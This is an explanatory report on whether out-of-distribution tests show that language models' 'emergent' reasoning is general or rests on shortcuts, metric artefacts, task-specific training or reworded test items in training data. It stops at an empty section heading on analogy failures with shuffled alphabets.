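# Out-of-distribution tests as a check on claims of emergent reasoning in language models

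## What is claimed, and what an out-of-distribution test adds

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Such models can also add numbers, solve word problems and draw conclusions from stated premises, although nobody wrote code for these tasks. Researchers often call these abilities "emergent", and some conclude that the models have learned to reason. Their usual evidence is a benchmark score, the share of items on a standard test that a model answers correctly. But a score can go up because the model has learned a procedure that works on any problem of the kind, or because it has learned patterns that hold in its training data and in tests that resemble that data. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the experimenter tries to tell which explanation is right by changing the problems in a stated way and checking whether the score drops.

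This literature uses "reasoning" loosely. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Huang and Chang (2022) describe it broadly as logical and systematic thinking that leads from evidence to a conclusion. They focus on informal deduction, such as inferring that whales have kidneys because whales are mammals and mammals have kidneys, and they found it unclear whether the models were "actually" doing it. OOD tests address the narrower question of whether a model's answers stay correct when the problems change, which experiments can answer.

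### Training and scoring

Training starts from a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Developers usually follow this stage, called pretraining, with further training on instructions, worked solutions or problems with checkable answers.

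Testers often use few-shot prompting, which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The tester puts a few solved examples before an unsolved one and compares the model's continuation with the correct answer, without changing the model's parameters. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples also include intermediate steps, and the model tends to write out its own steps before it answers. In a well-known example that Huang and Chang reproduce, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Two cans make six balls, and five plus six is eleven. A program that checks only the final number accepts eleven regardless of the steps that led to it.

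### Two distributions

A distribution, in this context, is a range of possible examples together with how often each one turns up. Write $P_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution behind a model's training examples and $P_{\text{test}}$ for the one behind a test. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a question, $y$ its correct answer, and $L$ a penalty, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of $f$ on a distribution $P$ is then

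$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

which is the average penalty over questions that arrive with the frequencies of $P$. An in-distribution test estimates this quantity for $P_{\text{train}}$, using new items from the same range as the training examples. An OOD test estimates it for some $P_{\text{test}}$ that differs from $P_{\text{train}}$. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines OOD performance in this way and adds that training leaves it undetermined, since the training procedure only ever measures error on in-domain examples. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. A model that gets 95% of familiar items right and 60% of altered ones has a gap of 35 points.

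Learning theory gives firm guarantees on the in-distribution side. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate a standard one. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all $n$ training examples, the examples are independent draws from $P_{\text{train}}$, and it takes $k$ bits to write the rule down. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate on that distribution is at most

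$$\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With made-up values, a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 training examples has an error rate below 0.7% on new examples, at 99% confidence. This guarantee applies only to examples drawn from $P_{\text{train}}$. Yang and colleagues point out that two rules can fit the training data and have comparable bounds, yet disagree outside that distribution.

A guarantee for a different distribution needs an extra term. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, use the largest difference in error between the two distributions that any candidate rule could show. For a single-step task the simplest version is

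$$R_{\text{test}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \sup_g\,|R_{\text{test}}(g)-R_{\text{train}}(g)|.$$

If even one available rule $g$ does well on the training distribution and badly on the test distribution, the last term is large and the bound guarantees very little, so researchers have to run the out-of-distribution test.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In the sciences generally, an emergent property is one that a whole system has and its parts lack, such as the wetness of water, which a single water molecule doesn't have. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, takes this novelty as the defining feature and notes that nobody has established whether sudden jumps or unpredictability are necessary or sufficient for it. Research on language models has mostly used the term differently. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, sort the claims in that research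 into three types: sharp improvements with scale, capabilities that nobody trained for, and internal "world models". They judge the evidence for all three provocative but incomplete.

The claim about scale comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Their best-known example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA improved sharply at about $10^{23}$ operations (68 billion parameters). For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer and colleagues cite figures from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*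 (2025): 1% accuracy at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting showed a similar threshold, beating ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, which led to the once-common idea that reasoning appears at about that size.

Wei and colleagues observe that all-or-nothing scoring may account for some of the abruptness. A bigger limitation for this report is that their definition compares small and large models on the same test, regardless of how the test relates to the training data. They also mention that more parameters may allow better memorization, so a jump in performance with scale could in principle come from greater memorization.

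Other authors call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it, and they have made this claim about numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. The strength of the claim depends on what the pretraining text contained, which outsiders can seldom check. Krakauer and colleagues go further, arguing that arithmetic is a function like any other and that extensive training on language may have unintentionally "programmed" it into the model. On this view, the ability is real but not very surprising.

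The world-model claim concerns what happens inside the network. Its standard example is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who examined its internal activity found a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues have reservations because another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because there was only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a network has formed compact internal variables that explain its behaviour, and a test of outward behaviour cannot establish that on its own.

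An OOD test can check only some of the assumptions behind a claim of emergence. According to Krakauer and colleagues, claims about scale and claims about untrained abilities both assume that the ability is new, general and independent of memorized data or shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that it was unexpected. They found none of these assumptions conclusively verified. An OOD test provides direct evidence about generality and shortcuts. It can't show whether anyone could have predicted the ability, and it can show that smaller models lack the ability only if researchers run the same altered test on them.

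### A general procedure or a shortcut

A model that passes an in-distribution test may have a general procedure, which gives right answers wherever the problem's rules apply, or it may have a shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that has low loss on the training distribution but far higher loss than the intended solution on a different distribution.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. At least three rules would produce this result: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by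 position. More tests on pictures of the same kind could not show which rule the network used. When the experimenters put the objects in other positions, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had been using position.

This situation is also common outside toy pictures. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics, the same training pipeline can return many predictors with equally strong held-out scores that behave very differently in use. A preference for simple rules does not always help, because the shortcut may be the simpler rule. Yang and colleagues describe calculations in which an intermediate value equals the final answer throughout the training data, so a model can learn to copy it. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*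 (2026), very small models produced perfectly valid bracket sequences in-distribution, even with more than a hundred brackets, but did not generalize to unfamiliar structures without further help. Nothing in their training favoured a solution more robust than the training loss required.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found the same pattern in logic. Each item lists facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice and asks whether a conclusion follows. They generated the items with two programs. The rules-first program picked facts and rules at random and then computed what was true. The labels-first program set what was true and then picked facts and rules to match. Either program can produce any item in the problem space, so the two sets differ only in how often each kind of item appears.

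Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, on each set. On items that need six steps of deduction, the rules-first BERT scored 95.5% on new rules-first items and 57.3% on labels-first items, not far above chance. The labels-first BERT showed a similar gap on items that need only two steps, scoring 99.9% on new labels-first items and 53.0% on rules-first items. BERT has the capacity to solve such problems, since a version whose parameters the researchers set by hand to carry out the deduction layer by layer solved problems of up to ten steps with 100% accuracy. The trained model instead relied on statistical features, such as the number of rules in an item. A given conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules, and in the rules-first set "true" is the right answer well over half the time once an item has more than 40 rules. Training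 on both sets together produced near-perfect scores on both, but a small change to the labels-first program then reduced accuracy on six-step items to 55.2%.

Models do not always learn the shortcut, however. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the experiment and found the same failure in BERT, but SIP-BART, a variant of BART, reached almost perfect accuracy on all three test sets, whichever set it was trained on.

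*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) gives several reasons not to read benchmark gains as gains in reasoning. Benchmark items enter training data soon after publication, which is called contamination. Even without seeing the answers, a model exposed to similar items learns the regularities of that test, much as coaching raises a person's IQ score but makes it a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. Developers choose architectures, data and settings with the benchmarks in mind. Few benchmark makers have checked whether high scores correlate with competence at anything else. In one of Fodor's examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a science benchmark's public, fixed physics questions and 26% of those with freshly generated data. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so contamination need not explain the whole 39-point gap.

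Fodor then makes a more contestable argument, that failures on altered problems show language models learn superficial heuristics instead of problem structure, and extends it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Fodor reasons that training on step-by-step solutions could teach a model to match steps, just as training taught earlier models to match answers. Writing in February 2025, Fodor acknowledged that these systems were too recent for any significant evaluation, so this part of the case was a prediction. Fodor also remarks that a problem in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians, may require insight from a human and still be solvable by a model using "complex but superficial heuristics". This is a fair caution, but if sceptics can say this after every success, no result could ever count against their view. The shortcut hypothesis has content only if it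 implies failure somewhere, and an OOD test specifies in advance where that failure should occur.

### The comparison in numbers

The figures in this example are invented and serve only to show how the inference runs. Call the general-procedure hypothesis $G$ and the shortcut hypothesis $S$, and start with even odds. Bayes' rule says how a test result should change them:

$$\frac{P(G\mid \text{result})}{P(S\mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid G)}{P(\text{result}\mid S)}$$

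Suppose a model with a general procedure passes an in-distribution test 95% of the time and a model with a shortcut passes it 90% of the time. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, the probability that the model has a general procedure after a pass is $0.95/(0.95+0.90)$, or about 51%. A pass is likely under both hypotheses, so it does little to distinguish them.

Suppose the model also takes an OOD test that a general procedure passes 80% of the time and a shortcut passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the weights become $0.95\times0.80=0.76$ for $G$ and $0.90\times0.10=0.09$ for $S$, and the probability of $G$ rises to about 89%. If it fails, the weights are 0.19 and 0.81, and the probability of $G$ drops to about 19%. Each additional in-distribution pass multiplies the odds of $G$ by only about 1.06, so it would take 39 independent passes to match the factor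 of eight from the single OOD pass. In practice the results would not be independent, because a shortcut that passes one in-distribution test will probably pass the next.

The general procedure gets only 80% here because a model can make mistakes even when its method is sound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it finishes a 20-step problem correctly about 82% of the time. Liang and colleagues prove a more careful version of this. They show that the error on a long chain is at most the sum of its steps' errors times a factor that does not depend on the chain's length, and that in the worst case error does accumulate that way. Their small models, after training on short or restricted chains with the steps written out, did generalize to longer unseen ones. A drop in accuracy on longer problems is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it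 looks, at least until someone works out how large a drop ordinary mistakes would produce.

The conclusion depends heavily on the two OOD pass rates. If the alteration is mild enough that a shortcut still passes 60% of the time, a pass raises $G$ only to about 58%. If the test is so harsh or badly posed that even a general procedure passes just 30% of the time, a failure leaves $G$ at about 45%. Many disputes over OOD results are disagreements about these two rates. Critics who call the altered problems too familiar are arguing that the shortcut's pass rate is higher, while those who call them unfair are arguing that the general procedure's is lower. There are also many possibilities between the two hypotheses, since a model may have a method that covers some changes and not others.

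Some evidence suggests that the example is too pessimistic about ordinary scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of image models on data including everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and found that in-distribution and OOD accuracy were strongly correlated. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats a similar tendency in language models as familiar, and as something that must be removed statistically before OOD results can be compared. So a higher benchmark score is often a reasonable guide to which of two models will cope better with a shift. It is a much worse guide to how far either model's accuracy will fall, because the correlation can be strong even if every model loses thirty points. The correlation can also weaken or reverse. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image distortions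 and for tissue slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make it negative, so that models with better in-distribution scores do worse out of distribution.

### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" means little until the experimenter says in what respect. Six kinds of change cover most tests of reasoning.

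| Shift | What the experimenter changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Names, numbers, wording or position; the method of solution stays the same | Stars and moons in new corners of the picture |
| Rule | One rule of a familiar task | Addition in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12 |
| Length or complexity | The number of steps or parts | Training on problems of at most four steps, testing on up to eleven |
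| Combination | The way familiar parts go together | English to German, after training only on English to French and French to German |
| Task | The job itself | Training on one set of instructions, testing on another |
| Date | When the material appeared | Questions written after the model's training data ends |

Each kind places different demands on a model, so passing one does not mean it will pass the others. The length example comes from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), where a small model generalized to the longer problems. That result does not show how the same model would do if a rule changed. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests a change of rule by having models write programs in esoteric programming languages, with mainstream languages as the in-distribution reference. Without that reference, a low score could simply mean that the underlying problems were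 hard.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, offer a more systematic scheme, based on 449 papers and 619 experiments. They classify studies along five axes: the motive, the type of generalization, the kind of statistical shift, the source of the shift, and the stage between pretraining and testing at which it occurs. They distinguish six types of generalization: compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains (including time periods), and robustness to misleading patterns in the data. They define the kinds of statistical shift by splitting a distribution into two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. A covariate shift changes only the questions, $p(x)$, a label shift changes only the correct answers to them, $p(y\mid x)$, and a full shift changes both.

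A fair test of a changed rule has to include the rule in the prompt. If the prompt is only "5 + 6" and the grader expects 12, the same question has been given a new answer, and it is hard to say what good generalization would be. Adding that the numbers are in base 9 makes the question new, and its answer then follows from the prompt. Hupkes and colleagues describe this change as turning a label shift into a covariate shift.

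They also use a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume the test data differs from the training data without checking, often because the training data is not public. Their example is BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. Four of the eight few-shot jumps that Wei and colleagues plot come from BIG-Bench, including the one in arithmetic, so the curves don't show how far those arithmetic problems were from anything in the training text. When the training data is on the scale of the web, whether a given item lies outside it can be disputed. An experimenter who deliberately alters a problem and scores both versions knows at least one difference between them.

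## Emergent jumps that shrink once training data is controlled for

Wei and colleagues reported jumps in benchmark scores. Besides model size, these scores depend on how the grader treats partly correct answers, how much the model was trained on that type of task, and whether the training data included reworded test items. Researchers have varied each of these three factors separately and found that any of them can raise a score without a new general ability to reason.

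### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many published jumps come from the scoring rule. Cross-entropy loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss per token for a model with $N$ parameters is $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting a given token right is then

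$$p(N)=\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which also rises smoothly. But an exact-match grader gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If the answer has $L$ tokens and errors are independent, the model gets full credit with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For a ten-token answer, the two measures look very different:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
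|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes an average of two errors but adds less than three points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 80% to 99% removes about as many errors and adds about 80 points. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model with 60% per-token accuracy has about a 55% chance of scoring zero, so it may look unable to do the task. These calculations assume independent errors, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not accurate, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

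"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept exact-match scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had annotated by hand in BIG-Bench occurred under exact match or under multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The researchers also produced a jump where nobody had reported one, using small image networks that reconstructed pictures. The error fell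 steadily as the networks grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when only pictures below a fixed error were counted.

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what matters. A user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not much help. This is a good reason to care about the jump, but the underlying ability could still be improving gradually. Wei's objection about prediction seems stronger. A smooth measure makes a jump predictable only if someone can use it, before training the large model, to work out when exact-match accuracy will rise sharply, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued similarly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the abilities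 are "still unpredictable" without a way to tell which metrics will improve abruptly and when.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei points to a task of transliterating words into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even cross-entropy loss has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the similar C-Eval during models' pretraining. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score (a squared-error measure of the model's probabilities) all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the results of small addition models trained from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions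 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures.

Schaeffer and colleagues also searched BIG-Bench automatically, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. That search can miss jumps, because it relies on an "emergence score" that divides the total rise in performance by a typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the cutoff even though the last step is 70 points.

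The metric explains some jumps and not others, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper means language models cannot have emergent abilities. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested. Where the metric does explain a jump, a large model can still do sums that a small one almost always gets wrong, but the sharp curve is no longer evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Rescoring does not show how the model gets its answers, since per-token accuracy could rise smoothly through memorization or through learning to carry digits.

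### Training on the test task

A model can also score better because its developers prepared it for that type of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the mix of web text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard it as cheating, and it can happen without any test items in the training data.

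*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for deliberately matching pretraining data to benchmarks. The method converts benchmark examples and ten million documents sampled from the pretraining pool into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar. It ranks the documents by their closeness to the benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict that ranking for the rest of the pool, and uses the predictions to filter the pool. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark example, so a search for copied questions would probably find little.

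Outsiders rarely know how much preparation of this sort a model has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to equalize it by giving every model more:

1. They tested 56 base models, which have had pretraining but no separate instruction tuning, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.
2. They fitted a curve of accuracy against pretraining computation. At equal computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.
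3. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.
4. They tested the models again and refitted the curve. The gap between newer and older models was now about half a point on each benchmark and not statistically significant.

They chose November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Moving the date by two months made little difference. The older models gained most from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received similar training.

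Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies outscored the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups then removed the lead. In the second, the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense completions). Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer text. They led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, switching from letters to answer texts shrank the newer models' lead to under a point. Much of their advantage seems to have been skill at answering multiple-choice questions, with little sign that they knew more.

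The adjustment changes model rankings considerably. On MMLU, models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16. Before the adjustment, the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little task material, scored no better than chance at any size, while the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly superior. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all followed nearly the same curve.

Fine-tuning on task examples also lowers the scale at which emergence appears. Among older models without fine-tuning, MMLU scores rose above chance at about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations of pretraining, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about $5.6\times10^{20}$ operations, which is about 23 times less computation and roughly the scale of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. On GSM8K, the threshold fell from $2.2\times10^{22}$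 to $1.3\times10^{21}$ operations after 320,000 examples. A straight line against the logarithm of computation also fit the MMLU results much better, explaining 63% of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the MMLU jump, so task preparation explains something about the jump that the choice of metric does not.

After fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples, the adjusted scores may mostly measure how well a model learns from that training, rather than what it could do before. But the original scores also reflect such training, in different and mostly undisclosed amounts. The adjustment also leaves some of the newer models' lead in place. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, their lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark from 1.6 to 1.3. Both differences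 remained significant. Some of the remaining lead on MMLU Pro may be due to format, because the fine-tuning questions mostly had four options. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the adjusted lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

When models receive the same amount of task-specific training, those with more pretraining computation still do better, and the improvement is gradual enough to forecast from much smaller models. The claim that an ability was absent below some size looks much weaker, since a model a small fraction of that size began to show it after modest task-specific training.

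Researchers now apply the same adjustment to models trained specifically to reason. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) wanted to avoid choosing a fine-tuning set, because that choice alone changed a model's accuracy by more than 16 points on one mathematics benchmark. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. For a base model with seven billion parameters, this nearly erased its average 27-point deficit against versions fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, while learning from a stronger model can produce more lasting gains. However,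 their procedure may teach more than format. They checked for overfitting by training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half, which rules out memorized questions but not skills that work only on that benchmark.

### Reworded test items in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches test items, but this can miss reworded items. For example, "the sum of the even numbers in a list" and "add up every entry divisible by two" describe the same programming exercise but share few words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such pairs semantic duplicates, and they call training on semantic duplicates of test items soft contamination.

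Spiesberger and colleagues could measure how common semantic duplicates are because the developers of Olmo 3 published its training data. They computed embeddings for the entire post-training dataset, searched it for the texts closest to each benchmark item, and used a language model to judge which were the same problem. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the test set of CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, and for 100% of the test set of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. These duplicates remained despite the Olmo team's strong efforts to filter them out. Spiesberger and colleagues lacked the resources to search the full pretraining text in the same way, so the true extent is probably greater. They also warn against treating Olmo as unusually contaminated, since few other developers release enough data to check.

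To see how duplicates affect scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each of the three. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers, given as a range where the researchers tried several kinds of rewording.

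| Benchmark | Before | Unseen half, after exact copies | Unseen half, after reworded copies | Related benchmark, before and after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 | True Detective: 28.3, then 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, then 49.3 to 50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, then 67.0 |

Fine-tuning on reworded copies of half of the MuSR benchmark raised accuracy on the other half by up to 22 points but did not change accuracy on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar to the MuSR items but not duplicates made little difference, so general practice with the topic does not explain the gain.

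The effect varies a lot, though. Rewordings did not help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score. That result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training already included exact copies of about half the puzzles. On MBPP, the gain carried over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, which suggests that the model got generally better at short Python problems. The flat result on True Detective is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores near chance on that benchmark, and a test that hard may not register a modest improvement.

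In a separate experiment, they used a more realistic rate of duplication, taken from MBPP, where about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given test item. They reproduced that rate for MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded copies of 125 items. Accuracy on unseen items was higher than after clean fine-tuning, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, all with seven to nine billion parameters. Part of the Olmo difference was due to the clean model getting worse during training. Although the rate is realistic per item, 5% of the fine-tuning data concerned a single benchmark, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large in the leading companies' much bigger training runs.

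### Why a held-out set can miss this

The usual safeguard against contamination is a held-out set. If a model has memorized test items, it should do better on them than on similar items the testers withheld. This works for simple memorization. After training on exact copies of half of MBPP, Olmo 3 scored 63.0% on that half and 48.8% on the other, a gap that reveals the contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also attributes gains to superficial memorization in small models whose pretraining data included exact copies of a mathematics test.

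On MuSR there was no such difference. After training on the most heavily altered rewordings of half the benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 87.5% on that half and 87.9% on the other. A tester who had held out the second half would have found a gain of about 22 points and no sign of contamination. The held-out items were new to the model, but they had the same kinds of story and question as the reworded ones, so training had made them in-distribution. They correctly measured how well the model would do on more MuSR problems, but could not show whether it had become better at reasoning about anything else.

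Keeping a test secret or making a new one does not remove the advantage of having practised its format. The Hugging Face leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had adopted GPQA, a set of science questions with restricted access, and MuSR, then a recent benchmark, partly because contamination seemed unlikely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models still led on both by about 1.5 points, and that the lead vanished once every model had practised multiple-choice questions. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep changing, which are harder to duplicate, but models familiar with the format would still have an advantage on new items. Their other recommendation, which addresses this more directly, is that testers report a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model already scores well above chance, and be suspicious if only the target score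 rises.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains as confounded and "partially shallow", but explicitly say they are not illusory. A model that goes from 66% to 88% on unseen stories has learned something, and the HumanEval result shows that such learning sometimes carries over to other tasks. They also raise an objection to their own project: developers may no longer need out-of-distribution generalization if they can bring every common task into the training data. That could produce a very useful model, but its high scores would be expected from its training and would give little reason to think it had acquired a reasoning ability nobody trained for.

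## Analogies and arithmetic with changed rules

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on a range of analogy problems. GPT-3 attempted the problems zero-shot, meaning without training on the task, and matched or beat people in most settings. The three psychologists concluded that it had acquired an emergent ability to solve such problems. By "emergent" they meant that nobody had trained it to do this, and their claim did not depend on comparing small models with large ones. Other researchers then altered the problems so that familiar material would help less. GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did much worse, and the two sides disagreed about why.

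### The claim about GPT-3

Webb and colleagues used four tasks. In the digit matrices, the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid by working out the rule that the other cells follow. If the first two rows are 2 3 4 and 3 4 5, a last row that starts with 4 5 needs a 6. In letter-string problems, the solver sees one string change into another and makes the same change to a new string. The third task uses pairs of related words. In the fourth, the solver reads a short story and picks the other story whose chain of causes matches it.

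GPT-3 beat the average UCLA undergraduate on the matrices and the letter strings, although the best student solved every matrix. People did better than GPT-3 on the stories. Across problem types, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39 on the matrices and 0.70 on the letter strings. Webb and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may work through analogies somewhat as people do. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suggest that the correlation may instead arise because people write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so the training text contains fewer of them.

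In a typical letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. Someone could also read the rule as "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e, which fits the example equally well. Graders count i j k m as correct because it reflects the more abstract rule, and most people give that answer.

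These puzzles date from the 1980s and several websites discuss them, so GPT-3 may have met similar ones in training. It had certainly met the alphabet. Hodel and West therefore told it to use a shuffled one instead, which is easier to read in groups of five:

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

Suppose b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c in the same way. In the reordered alphabet, n comes right after t, so the last letter has moved forward one place. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. In a harder version, the last letter moves forward two places. For example, x y l k becomes x y l b, skipping w, so t n j r becomes t n j a, skipping q.

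### Failures in a shuffled alphabet

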